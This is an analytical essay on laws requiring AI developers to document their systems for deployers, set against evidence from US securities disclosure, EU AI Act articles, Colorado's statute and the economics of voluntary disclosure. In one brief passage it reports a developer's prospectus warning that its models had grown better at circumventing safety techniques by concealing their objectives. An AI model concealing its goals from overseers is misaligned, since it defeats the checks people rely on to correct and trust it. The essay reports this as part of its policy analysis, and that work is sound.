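# Mandatory disclosure from AI developers to deployers, judged by the evidence from securities regulation

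## Developers, deployers and the securities model of disclosure

A disclosure mandate, such as a food labelling rule, is a legal duty to give specified information to specified recipients. Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now require the companies that build AI systems to document those systems, including their known limitations, for the businesses that use them. These duties are recent, and evidence about their effects is thin. United States securities regulation has required companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances and risks since the 1930s, so economists have had decades to study its effects. How far that experience can guide a rule for AI depends on who holds the information in each setting, who receives it, and what the recipient can do with it.

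### From the model to the workplace

A developer builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others. Many products now start from a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. A company that does this is a downstream provider. It might add its own instructions and data to the model and sell the result as software for screening job applicants. It receives documentation from its supplier, and it is itself a developer to its own customers. The deployer is the organisation at the end of the chain that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital.

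Parties further down this chain know less about the model. The developer of a general-purpose model knows what data went into training, which tests the model failed and what changed between versions, but it usually does not know that somebody will use the model to rank nurses or warehouse staff. The downstream provider knows about that use, how it set up the product, how the product scored on the task it is sold for, and what other customers have complained about, but it can see little of the underlying model. The deployer knows its own applicants or patients and how closely its staff check the output, but it has seen none of the tests. Some of what the deployer knows would be useful to the provider and developer, but a duty on developers to inform deployers does not require deployers to share it.

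Developers usually pass information to deployers through a model card, a document that describes a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in 2019. They wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people and different conditions, because a good average can hide bad results for some of them. Developers of large models publish longer versions called system cards, which often exceed a hundred pages and cover tests for dangerous capabilities, the model's behaviour under pressure and its safeguards. Even an excellent system card for a general-purpose model can contain nothing about hiring, because its writers had no particular use in mind. Information about how well a product performs a specific task has to come from the company that built the product for that task.

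### How securities disclosure works

American securities law addresses a similar imbalance, since a company's managers know more about it than the people who might buy its shares. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which require companies to register before they offer shares to the public and to report regularly afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) administers both acts. Most of the information companies disclose is in four filings.

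| Filing | When the company files it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1 for most first-time sellers) | Before it first sells shares to the public | The business, its finances, its management and its risks; the main part becomes the prospectus that investors receive |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Once a year | Audited financial statements, management's explanation of the results, risks |
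| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | After each of the first three quarters | Unaudited financial statements and important changes since the annual report |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Generally within four business days of certain events | The event itself, such as a major contract, a bankruptcy or a serious cyberattack |

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Mealey's *SEC Proposes Amendments To Allow Semiannual Reporting By Companies On New Forms* (2026). In late November a group of Wharton professors were still arguing against the proposal in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

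Regulation S-K sets out what these forms must contain apart from the financial statements. It dates from the early 1980s and covers topics from the description of the business to executive pay, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains. Item 105 requires a section headed "Risk Factors", in which the company discusses the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. This is the part of the forms that most resembles a list of a product's limitations. "Material" means, roughly, important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. Each risk factor is a passage in that section describing something that could harm the company or its investors.

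Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went through the whole procedure in 2026. On 1 June it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its Form S-1 to the SEC for review (Anthropic, 2026). The public version appeared on 26 October. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares the same day (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next morning. An effective registration statement allows the company to sell its shares, but it does not mean that the SEC considers them a good investment or has checked each statement in the document.

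The risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Long lists are normal when a company goes public, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted, but some of these entries were unusual. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". That last admission matters for any documentation rule because a developer can pass on only what it has found out.

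Despite the warnings, the shares sold at $83, above the company's earlier range of $70 to $78. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the sale was the largest of its kind on record. Investors may still have read the warnings and paid less because of them, but nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with a shorter list.

The documents are only one part of the securities disclosure system. Companies file them through EDGAR, a free, searchable public database, so rivals, journalists and academics see the same text as shareholders. Independent auditors examine the annual financial statements and give an opinion on them, but that opinion does not cover the risk factors. SEC staff read filings, write to companies to ask for more detail, and can bring enforcement cases. Investors who lose money can sue over false or misleading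 statements. Analysts at banks and investment funds use the filings to produce forecasts and recommendations. Their clients trade on that work, so a share's price can reflect a disclosure that most shareholders never read, but a hospital choosing diagnostic software has no such price to consult.

### The proposal to carry the model over to AI

The fullest case for applying this system to AI comes from the AI Disclosures Project, which the technologist Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss lead at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. In *One Year Later*, O'Reilly (2025) republished an early essay arguing that the accountants who standardised financial reporting after 1929 wrote down what well-run businesses already did to understand their own finances. The laws of 1933 and 1934 then made regular reporting compulsory but left the details to the accounting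 profession. Once standard reports existed, banks asked for them before lending and buyers before acquiring a company, so much of the checking happened without the government. O'Reilly wants AI to follow the same path. Regulators would begin by requiring developers to disclose the measurements and controls they already use, and the industry would develop these into "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles".

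One weakness of the analogy is that accountants had centuries of shared practice to codify, and AI developers do not. In the 2025 foreword to the essay, the AI Disclosures Project reports that it "didn't get very far initially" because it was hard to write a standard language for such a young technology. The project then turned to the logs and monitoring dashboards that technology companies already keep, and to technical protocols with disclosure built into them. By 2026, the web page for the project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* listed an essay by O'Reilly subtitled "From disclosures to protocols to markets".

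The project's most concrete plan, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), models AI disclosure on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. Under that rule, a public company must report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days and describe its handling of cyber risk every year in its 10-K. The plan would add an 8-K item for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends. A standing section of the 10-K would describe how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests it and which suppliers it relies on. The SEC would publish guidance on what counts as material and prosecute exaggerated claims about AI. A change to a model or a new capability would not trigger a report unless it affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results.

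Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that AI "needs a prospectus". They claim that this kind of disclosure disciplines companies as well as informing investors, because capital becomes cheaper for firms that manage AI well and more expensive for firms that do not.

To support the claim that present disclosure falls short, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They had a small language model sort those with enough text by tone, and it labelled 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. They read the imbalance as a sign that companies use the form to advertise and seldom to warn. That may be right, but the reporting rules also favour good news. A company that signs an important cloud contract has to report it on an 8-K whether or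 not anything has gone wrong, while general warnings about risk belong in the annual report. Strauss and colleagues also count securities class actions over statements about AI, finding 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 up to the time of writing. They call this a near-exponential rise, but three figures are weak evidence for that. They write that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked", but offer no measurement of their own to support this.

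One of their premises is also out of date. In October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and so outside the reporting system, and the project wanted Congress to undo the 2012 legal changes that made it easier for large companies to stay private. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and OpenAI does not plan to do so until 2027.

### Investors and deployers need different facts

The SEC plan would inform investors, whereas the documentation rules that legislators are now writing are meant for organisations about to use an AI system. A filing written for investors can leave out what those organisations need. Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, arguing that the prospectus presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the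 loss of skills among people who depend on it, although both could matter a good deal to a hospital. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else.

Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, compared what one developer disclosed to investors in its prospectus with what it disclosed to customers. She took six risks from the prospectus that might change what a user, a parent or a business customer would decide, and looked for each on the pages those people would normally reach. One appeared in full, four appeared in a weaker form or only on research pages that a customer would have to go looking for, and one appeared only in the prospectus. On age limits, for instance, the help page describes systems for detecting users under 18, while the prospectus discloses that minors have got through. Ball is one practitioner who chose and scored the six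 items herself, and she examined only one company, so the proportions mean little. Her comparison does show that a developer can put a specific limitation in writing, under threat of lawsuits, without the people who use the product coming across it.

### A résumé-ranking tool

A hypothetical vendor sells employers a tool that ranks résumés and proposes a shortlist. In the vendor's own tests, the tool shortlists 40% of applicants overall but only 30% of equally qualified applicants with career gaps, perhaps from illness or raising children. One employer that deploys the tool receives 2,000 applications a year, 400 of them from people with such gaps. At the 30% rate, the tool shortlists 120 of those 400, about 40 fewer than it would at the overall rate.

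The vendor has both percentages on file. If the vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, that company probably has neither figure, because it never tested this product on this task. The employer sees a ranked list that looks reasonable. It could uncover the problem by recording which applicants have gaps and comparing the two groups' rates after a year, but it could not tell from a raw difference whether the people with gaps were less qualified. To find out, it would have to assess several hundred résumés without the tool, which it bought to avoid that work.

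Rules written for investors would not reliably close this gap. A private vendor files no annual report. A listed vendor might reasonably decide that the shortfall is too small to matter to its shareholders, at least until a lawsuit or a lost contract makes it expensive. It could include a risk factor stating that its products may produce biased results, but the employer could do very little with that statement. With the two percentages, the employer could work out from its own records that the tool will pass over about 40 people a year whom the employer might have wanted to interview.

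## What the law now requires developers to tell deployers

The two main laws that would make the résumé vendor warn its customers have not yet taken effect. Colorado's begins on 1 January 2027, and the corresponding part of the European Union's AI Act begins on 2 December 2027. Another part of the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build products on those models, but an employer or hospital sees it only if those companies pass it on.

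### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, calls a developer a "provider". Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and it must enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII:

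- the tasks the model is intended for and the kinds of system that can incorporate it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model works with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
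- the technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it

This list does not require developers to disclose test results or known failures. The duty to disclose limitations comes only from the general standard in Article 53(1)(b), which does not specify which limitations count or how precisely developers must describe them. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the whole duty, unless the model is among the most capable, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

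These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which supervises model developers through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a vendor that relies on an older model may have to wait for that model's documentation.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that marks each entry as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers that sign the chapter promise to give downstream providers the entries meant for them, and to answer requests for further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model or comply with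 the Act. They must answer within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

That second promise may be more useful to a vendor than the form. The résumé vendor could ask whether the developer has ever tested how the model scores people with career gaps, which no standard form would cover. The developer could truthfully answer that it has not, and the Code would not require it to run the test. The Code is also voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers outside the Code must still comply with Article 53, but the Act sets no 14-day limit.

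### What regulators receive and vendors do not

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much a vendor needs from its supplier. The paper, by researchers at universities in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, applies the AI Act's requirements to a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's model to read résumés, score applicants and produce a shortlist. It breaks the requirements into 94 checklist items and lists 488 questions that a vendor should be able to answer with evidence.

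A vendor cannot answer some of these questions alone. One concerns how the system computes its score and whether the vendor can see the whole computation, including the outside model's part. Punzi and colleagues suggest the supplier's model card as one piece of evidence for this. Another question concerns errors that begin in someone else's system, since a supplier's update could change applicants' scores even if the vendor's own software stays the same. For several questions, a vendor using an open model could run analyses that a closed model does not permit.

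Their main legal finding is that Annex XII gives vendors only "a strict subset" of the documentation in Annex XI, which developers must supply to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI also covers the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the amount of data, and how the developer obtained it, selected it and checked it for bias. For models with systemic risk, it adds evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Code's form largely keeps this division between what vendors and authorities receive.

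Calling Annex XII a "strict subset" of Annex XI is slightly too strong, because Annex XII contains a few practical items, such as software versions, that Annex XI lacks. But the finding holds for the information that matters most here. A company building a hiring tool on the model has no explicit right to a description of how the developer looked for bias in the training data, which a regulator can get.

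Punzi and colleagues compared legal texts, however, and did not survey what vendors receive. The annex sets a minimum, and some developers publish system cards that go well beyond it. Vendors may also have a stronger claim than the paper suggests. It takes the "good understanding" standard from recital 101, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, but the same standard appears in Article 53(1)(b) and is therefore binding. But the article also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and it does not say how much a developer may withhold and still meet the standard.

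Even with all the information in Annex XI, the résumé vendor would have to test its finished product to learn how it treats career gaps. The missing information would help more with finding the cause of a poor result and judging whether the model's next version is likely to have the same problem.

Article 25(4) is meant to fill such gaps by contract. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This covers the résumé vendor and its model supplier. The two companies must work out the details themselves, and a small vendor buying access to a leading model on standard terms has little power to negotiate. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper.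 Vendors can borrow from clauses drafted with the Commission's support for public procurement, or from samples by the Society for Computers and Law, a British association.

### Instructions for high-risk systems in the EU

Article 13 governs what the developer must tell the employer. It applies to high-risk systems, which include systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Some systems in the listed fields are exempt because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, so the résumé tool would be covered.

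The provider must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The minimum contents are more specific than those of Annex XII:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- its tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the measures used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level
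- known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse
- when appropriate, its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data and other relevant information about the training, validation and test data
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer explain and interpret the output
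- changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of its first conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements
- the measures for human oversight
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs

To satisfy the accuracy item, a provider has to name a measure and report a result; a general warning that the system makes mistakes is not enough. "Foreseeable" covers more than "known", because a provider may have been able to foresee a problem it never looked for. The item on groups is weaker, because "when appropriate" gives the provider some room to decide that a breakdown is unnecessary, and the article lists no groups that every provider must report on.

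Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed the high-risk duties through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. For more than a year, therefore, the EU can enforce a model developer's duty to document its model for the résumé vendor, while the vendor has no corresponding duty to the employer.

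### Colorado's first law and its replacement

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, Senate Bill 24-205. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to simplify it, and they later delayed its start from February to June 2026.

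Colorado replaced the act before that date. Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law dropped the impact assessments and the duty of care. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure, a lawsuit by xAI and the governor's concerns.

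The 2026 law keeps a shorter version of the documentation duty. The 2024 law would have required a developer to describe how it had evaluated the system for performance and discrimination before offering it, and to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable limitations. The 2026 law contains no separate duty to describe the evaluation, and it covers only known limitations.

### Section 6-1-1702 item by item

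The new law applies to automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law does not cover a tool that only summarises or organises information for a human reader. It also does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids them.

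Section 6-1-1702 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to make information about its system available to each deployer, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand. The developer must provide a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. It must also describe the categories of data used to train the system, including personal data, "to the extent known". A vendor that bought its model from another company may know very little about the training data.

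The developer must also disclose known limitations, including known risks and the circumstances in which nobody should use the system. The section does not require numbers, results by group, or any testing. If the résumé vendor had never compared applicants with and without career gaps, it would have no known limitation to report on that point.

The fourth item is instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and, where applicable, "meaningful human review". Under the statute's definition, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's material limitations and the principal factors behind its output. Section 6-1-1702 does not list those factors among the developer's required disclosures, so an employer who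 wants them would have to argue that the instructions are inadequate without them.

The last item is any information the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices to consumers. When a covered system contributes to a rejection, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and tell the person how to request more information. This includes the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used, but only to the extent that the developer has supplied these details.

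A developer may withhold trade secrets and other information that the law shields from disclosure, but "if information is withheld, the developer shall notify the deployer." This requirement appears in the item on consumer notices, so it might not apply when a developer withholds a known limitation. The notice need not describe what is missing or give a reason. Even a bare notice would be useful to an employer, who could then ask questions or choose another supplier.

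Colorado's rule on updates is more demanding. A developer must notify each deployer within a reasonable time of material updates, substantial modifications, and changes to the system's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect relevant performance. The definition covers changes to model parameters and default settings, so a vendor that switches to a new underlying model would often have to tell its customers. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also alerts each deployer directly. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and the notices for at least three years.

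All these duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions. A company that makes a component for such a system also counts as a developer, unless someone else built the component in without the company's actual knowledge. Even if the component maker knows, section 6-1-1702 describes documents for deployers and creates no express duty to the vendor in between. Colorado therefore has no clear counterpart to Article 53(1)(b), and the résumé vendor would depend on its contract with the model's developer for documentation.

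The law also exempts most of health care. Its documentation rules do not cover organisations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except in employment decisions, or medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. A hospital would get Colorado's documentation for software that screens its job applicants, but usually not for software that helps diagnose its patients. Some health software, however, has come under a separate federal model card rule.

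### The attorney general's rules and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, must adopt rules on the notices to rejected consumers and on their rights to correction and human review by 1 January 2027. The law takes effect the same day, so companies may have little time to adapt to the final text. Rules on section 6-1-1702 are optional, so the phrases that matter most to a deployer, such as "known limitations" and "within a reasonable time", could remain without official interpretation. The mandatory rules will still affect developers indirectly, because developers have to supply what deployers need for the notices to rejected consumers. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

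xAI's federal lawsuit to block the 2024 law may delay enforcement further. The attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to put enforcement on hold, and the court agreed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including the new law. When the firm wrote in May 2026, xAI had signalled that it would file a new motion for a preliminary injunction, due by 11 June.

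The order bars the attorney general from acting, even later, on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, a developer that supplied no documentation in January or February would face no state action for those months. The legal duty would still begin on 1 January unless the court granted the injunction.

### The Senate proposal

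No federal law imposes a general documentation duty on AI developers. On 24 September 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford presented a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Britt called it the AI Systems Transparency Act in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Companies would have to publicly disclose information about user data, safeguards and the risks of their models (Walter, 2026, *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*).

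In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the same senators called model cards and system cards the closest thing AI models have to nutrition labels. They argued that such reports let outside evaluators assess a model's risks and help organisations, governments and consumers make better decisions. The nutrition-label comparison fits a general-purpose model that millions of people use directly better than it fits a product such as the résumé tool.

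The bill has been introduced but not enacted, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. A separate House bill of March 2026, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the FTC decide what developers of high-impact models must give the agency and what they must publish. The Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026) lists disclosures including a summary of the training data, an account of how the developer trained the model, and whether it collects user data. California's SB 53, which is already in force, also relies on public disclosure, specifically about catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

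### The duties compared

| | EU, general-purpose models (Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 13) | Colorado (section 6-1-1702) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Companies that intend to build the model into their own systems | Deployers | Deployers |
| Content | Capabilities, limitations, technical properties, integration, data | Purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, group performance when appropriate, oversight, maintenance | Uses, training data categories, known limitations, instructions for use and review |
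| Trigger | Supplying a general-purpose model in the EU | Supplying a system in a high-risk category | Marketing, configuring, selling or licensing a system for consequential decisions |
| Updating | Duty to keep the documentation current | Planned changes and software updates described in the instructions | Direct notice of material changes within a reasonable time |
| Trade secrets | Protected | No exception in the article | Protected, with notice to the deployer if the developer withholds information |

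In the EU, from 2 December 2027, the résumé vendor would have to give the employer:

- its contact details and the purpose of the tool, such as the kinds of job it can rank applicants for
- a measure of accuracy, the result the tool achieved, and the circumstances that make it worse
- the risk that the tool will discriminate against some applicants
- when appropriate, its results for particular groups of applicants
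- the résumé formats and languages it can handle, with relevant information about the test data
- guidance on interpreting the ranking, overseeing the tool and keeping its logs
- planned changes, computing needs and maintenance

In Colorado, from 1 January 2027, it would have to give the employer:

- a general statement of what the tool is for and which uses are known to be harmful or inappropriate
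- the categories of training data, as far as the vendor knows them
- the tool's known limitations and risks, and when not to use it
- instructions for using and monitoring the tool and for reviewing its shortlists
- the tool's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it uses, for notices to rejected applicants
- notice of material updates, and notice if it withholds information

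The vendor knows from its tests that the tool favours applicants without career gaps over equally qualified applicants with them. In the EU, the vendor would find it hard to justify not disclosing this to deployers. Career gaps often result from illness or raising children, so the tool's preference could be disability or sex discrimination, which Article 13 treats as a risk to fundamental rights. The vendor could still argue that a shortlisting rate is not a measure of accuracy and that a breakdown by career history is not "appropriate".

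The shortfall counts as a known limitation under Colorado's statute, so the vendor would have to mention it in some form. The vendor might write that results "may vary for applicants with non-traditional work histories" and argue that this satisfies the statute. The employer could not tell from that sentence that the tool would pass over about 40 of its applicants a year.

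## Deciding whether developers would disclose without a mandate

A law that makes the résumé vendor report its 30% shortlisting rate achieves little if the vendor would have reported it anyway. Economists argue that, under certain conditions, sellers voluntarily disclose even bad results because buyers assume the worst about sellers that don't disclose. They call this unravelling. When one of the conditions fails, some sellers stay silent, and whether a mandate would help depends on which condition failed.

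### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

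The argument also works for quality in general. Suppose that products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, that each seller knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free, and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. A seller with quality 80 can gain 30 by proving it, and every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. Once they have all disclosed, the silent sellers range from 0 to 50, so buyers pay only 25 for an undocumented product. Sellers above 25 then have a reason to disclose, which lowers the price of an undocumented product to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. In the end, only a seller with quality 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing.

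Alert buyers would foresee this sequence and assume the worst from the start. Grossman showed that buyers can do this without past experience with the seller, and that the result holds even when the seller is a monopolist. The result is therefore relevant to new technologies, which often have few suppliers and inexperienced customers.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of the data he has about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this assumes buyers can verify each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know", so that they can detect any concealment.

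Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones. If the résumé vendor has ten test results and the employer will read three, the vendor reports the best three. An alert employer would infer that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but it would not learn the actual results.

### Why some sellers stay silent

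Disclosure can be expensive. A company may have to pay people to write up its results, and the results may help its rivals. Robert Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that such a cost stops the unravelling partway. In the 0-to-100 market, let c be the cost of disclosing and t the quality below which sellers stay silent. Undocumented products then have qualities between 0 and t, so alert buyers pay t/2 for them. A seller exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way. It earns t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, so:

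t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 10, sellers whose products are worth less than 20 stay silent. Buyers pay 10 for these products, which is their average worth, so silence does not systematically mislead anyone. A mandate would make the silent sellers, a fifth of the total, spend 10 each, and buyers would benefit only if knowing the exact quality helped them choose better.

Inattentive buyers cause a different problem. Suppose disclosure is free, but a share s of buyers take silence to mean average quality and pay 50. The remaining buyers correctly pay t/2. A silent seller does not know which kind of buyer it will meet, so on average it expects 50s + (1 − s)t/2. A seller at the threshold could get t by disclosing, so:

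t = 50s + (1 − s)t/2.

Doubling both sides and collecting the terms in t gives t(1 + s) = 100s, or t = 100s/(1 + s). If half of buyers are inattentive (s = 0.5), sellers whose products are worth less than about 33 stay silent. Those products are worth about 17 on average, but inattentive buyers pay 50 for them. A mandate would protect these buyers from overpaying. If disclosure also costs 10 (c = 10), the threshold rises to (100s + 2c)/(1 + s), or about 47, and nearly half of all sellers stay silent.

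Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that sellers can stay silent even when disclosure is free and every buyer is alert. This can happen whenever some sellers do not know their own quality and cannot prove their ignorance. Suppose a quarter of sellers in the 0-to-100 market have never tested their products. Informed sellers with a quality below about 33 can then stay silent and pass as untested. They also make up a quarter of the market (a third of the informed three quarters), and their products average about 17. The untested products average 50, so buyers pay about 33 for an undocumented product. An informed seller with a quality of 30 therefore does better by staying silent.

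A duty to disclose known results would force those informed sellers to reveal them, but only if someone could establish what the sellers knew. It would produce no information about the untested products.

### Do people assume the worst of silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If unravelling holds, every sender with a 2 or higher will reveal it, so silence means 1.

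Instead, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. When the researchers asked senders how they expected receivers to act, their answers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. If a receiver takes silence to mean the average number, 3, a sender with a 1 or a 2 gains by saying nothing, and the receiver's guess is on average twice as high as it should be.

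A guessing game is much simpler than a software purchase, and a hospital's procurement staff may be more suspicious than the players were. But software buyers also get less feedback. A receiver in a game can learn the right answer within seconds, while an employer may never learn that its résumé tool passed over good applicants.

### The argument over mandates in securities law

Two articles in the same 1984 volume of the *Virginia Law Review* set out the main positions on whether the law should require companies to inform investors. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*, relied partly on the unravelling argument, which holds that a company seeking investors' money has a reason to disclose because investors pay less for shares they know little about. The company can make its statements credible by hiring auditors and banks with reputations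 to protect, and fraud law can deal with lies. A mandate adds compliance costs, and regulators may require the wrong information.

For AI, this position means relying on private contracts. An employer can ask for test results before it signs, write a right to information into the contract, or buy from someone else. It can also ask for a warranty, which Grossman showed can replace disclosure when quality is too costly to describe or verify. Suppose software for reading invoices is worth $50,000 a year to a hospital if it works and $20,000 if it fails. With a warranty that pays $30,000 if the software fails, the hospital gets $50,000 either way, so it does not need to know the failure rate. A vendor whose product fails 10% of the time expects to pay $3,000 a year under the warranty, while one whose product fails half the time expects to pay $15,000. In Grossman's model, buyers infer that a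 seller offering less than full cover is hiding a high failure rate.

This works only if both sides can observe the failure and the buyer cannot affect how likely it is. With the résumé tool, the employer does not see how the people it rejected would have performed, and its own staff decide how closely to follow the ranking. A vendor could still promise to cover the cost of discrimination lawsuits, but that would not reveal which applicants the tool tends to pass over.

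In *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System*, John Coffee argued for a mandate partly because information about companies resembles a public good. People who did not pay for research can still benefit from it, so investors do too little of it. Competing investors also waste money researching the same facts. A mandate makes the company, which already has the facts, supply them once. Coffee also doubted that managers' interests reliably match those of shareholders. For example, managers who plan to buy the company gain from a low share price.

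The point about duplicated work carries over well to AI. If 500 employers use the same résumé tool, it makes little sense for each to investigate how the tool treats career gaps when the vendor can run one test for all of them. Each employer would still have to check whether its own applicants differ from those in the test.

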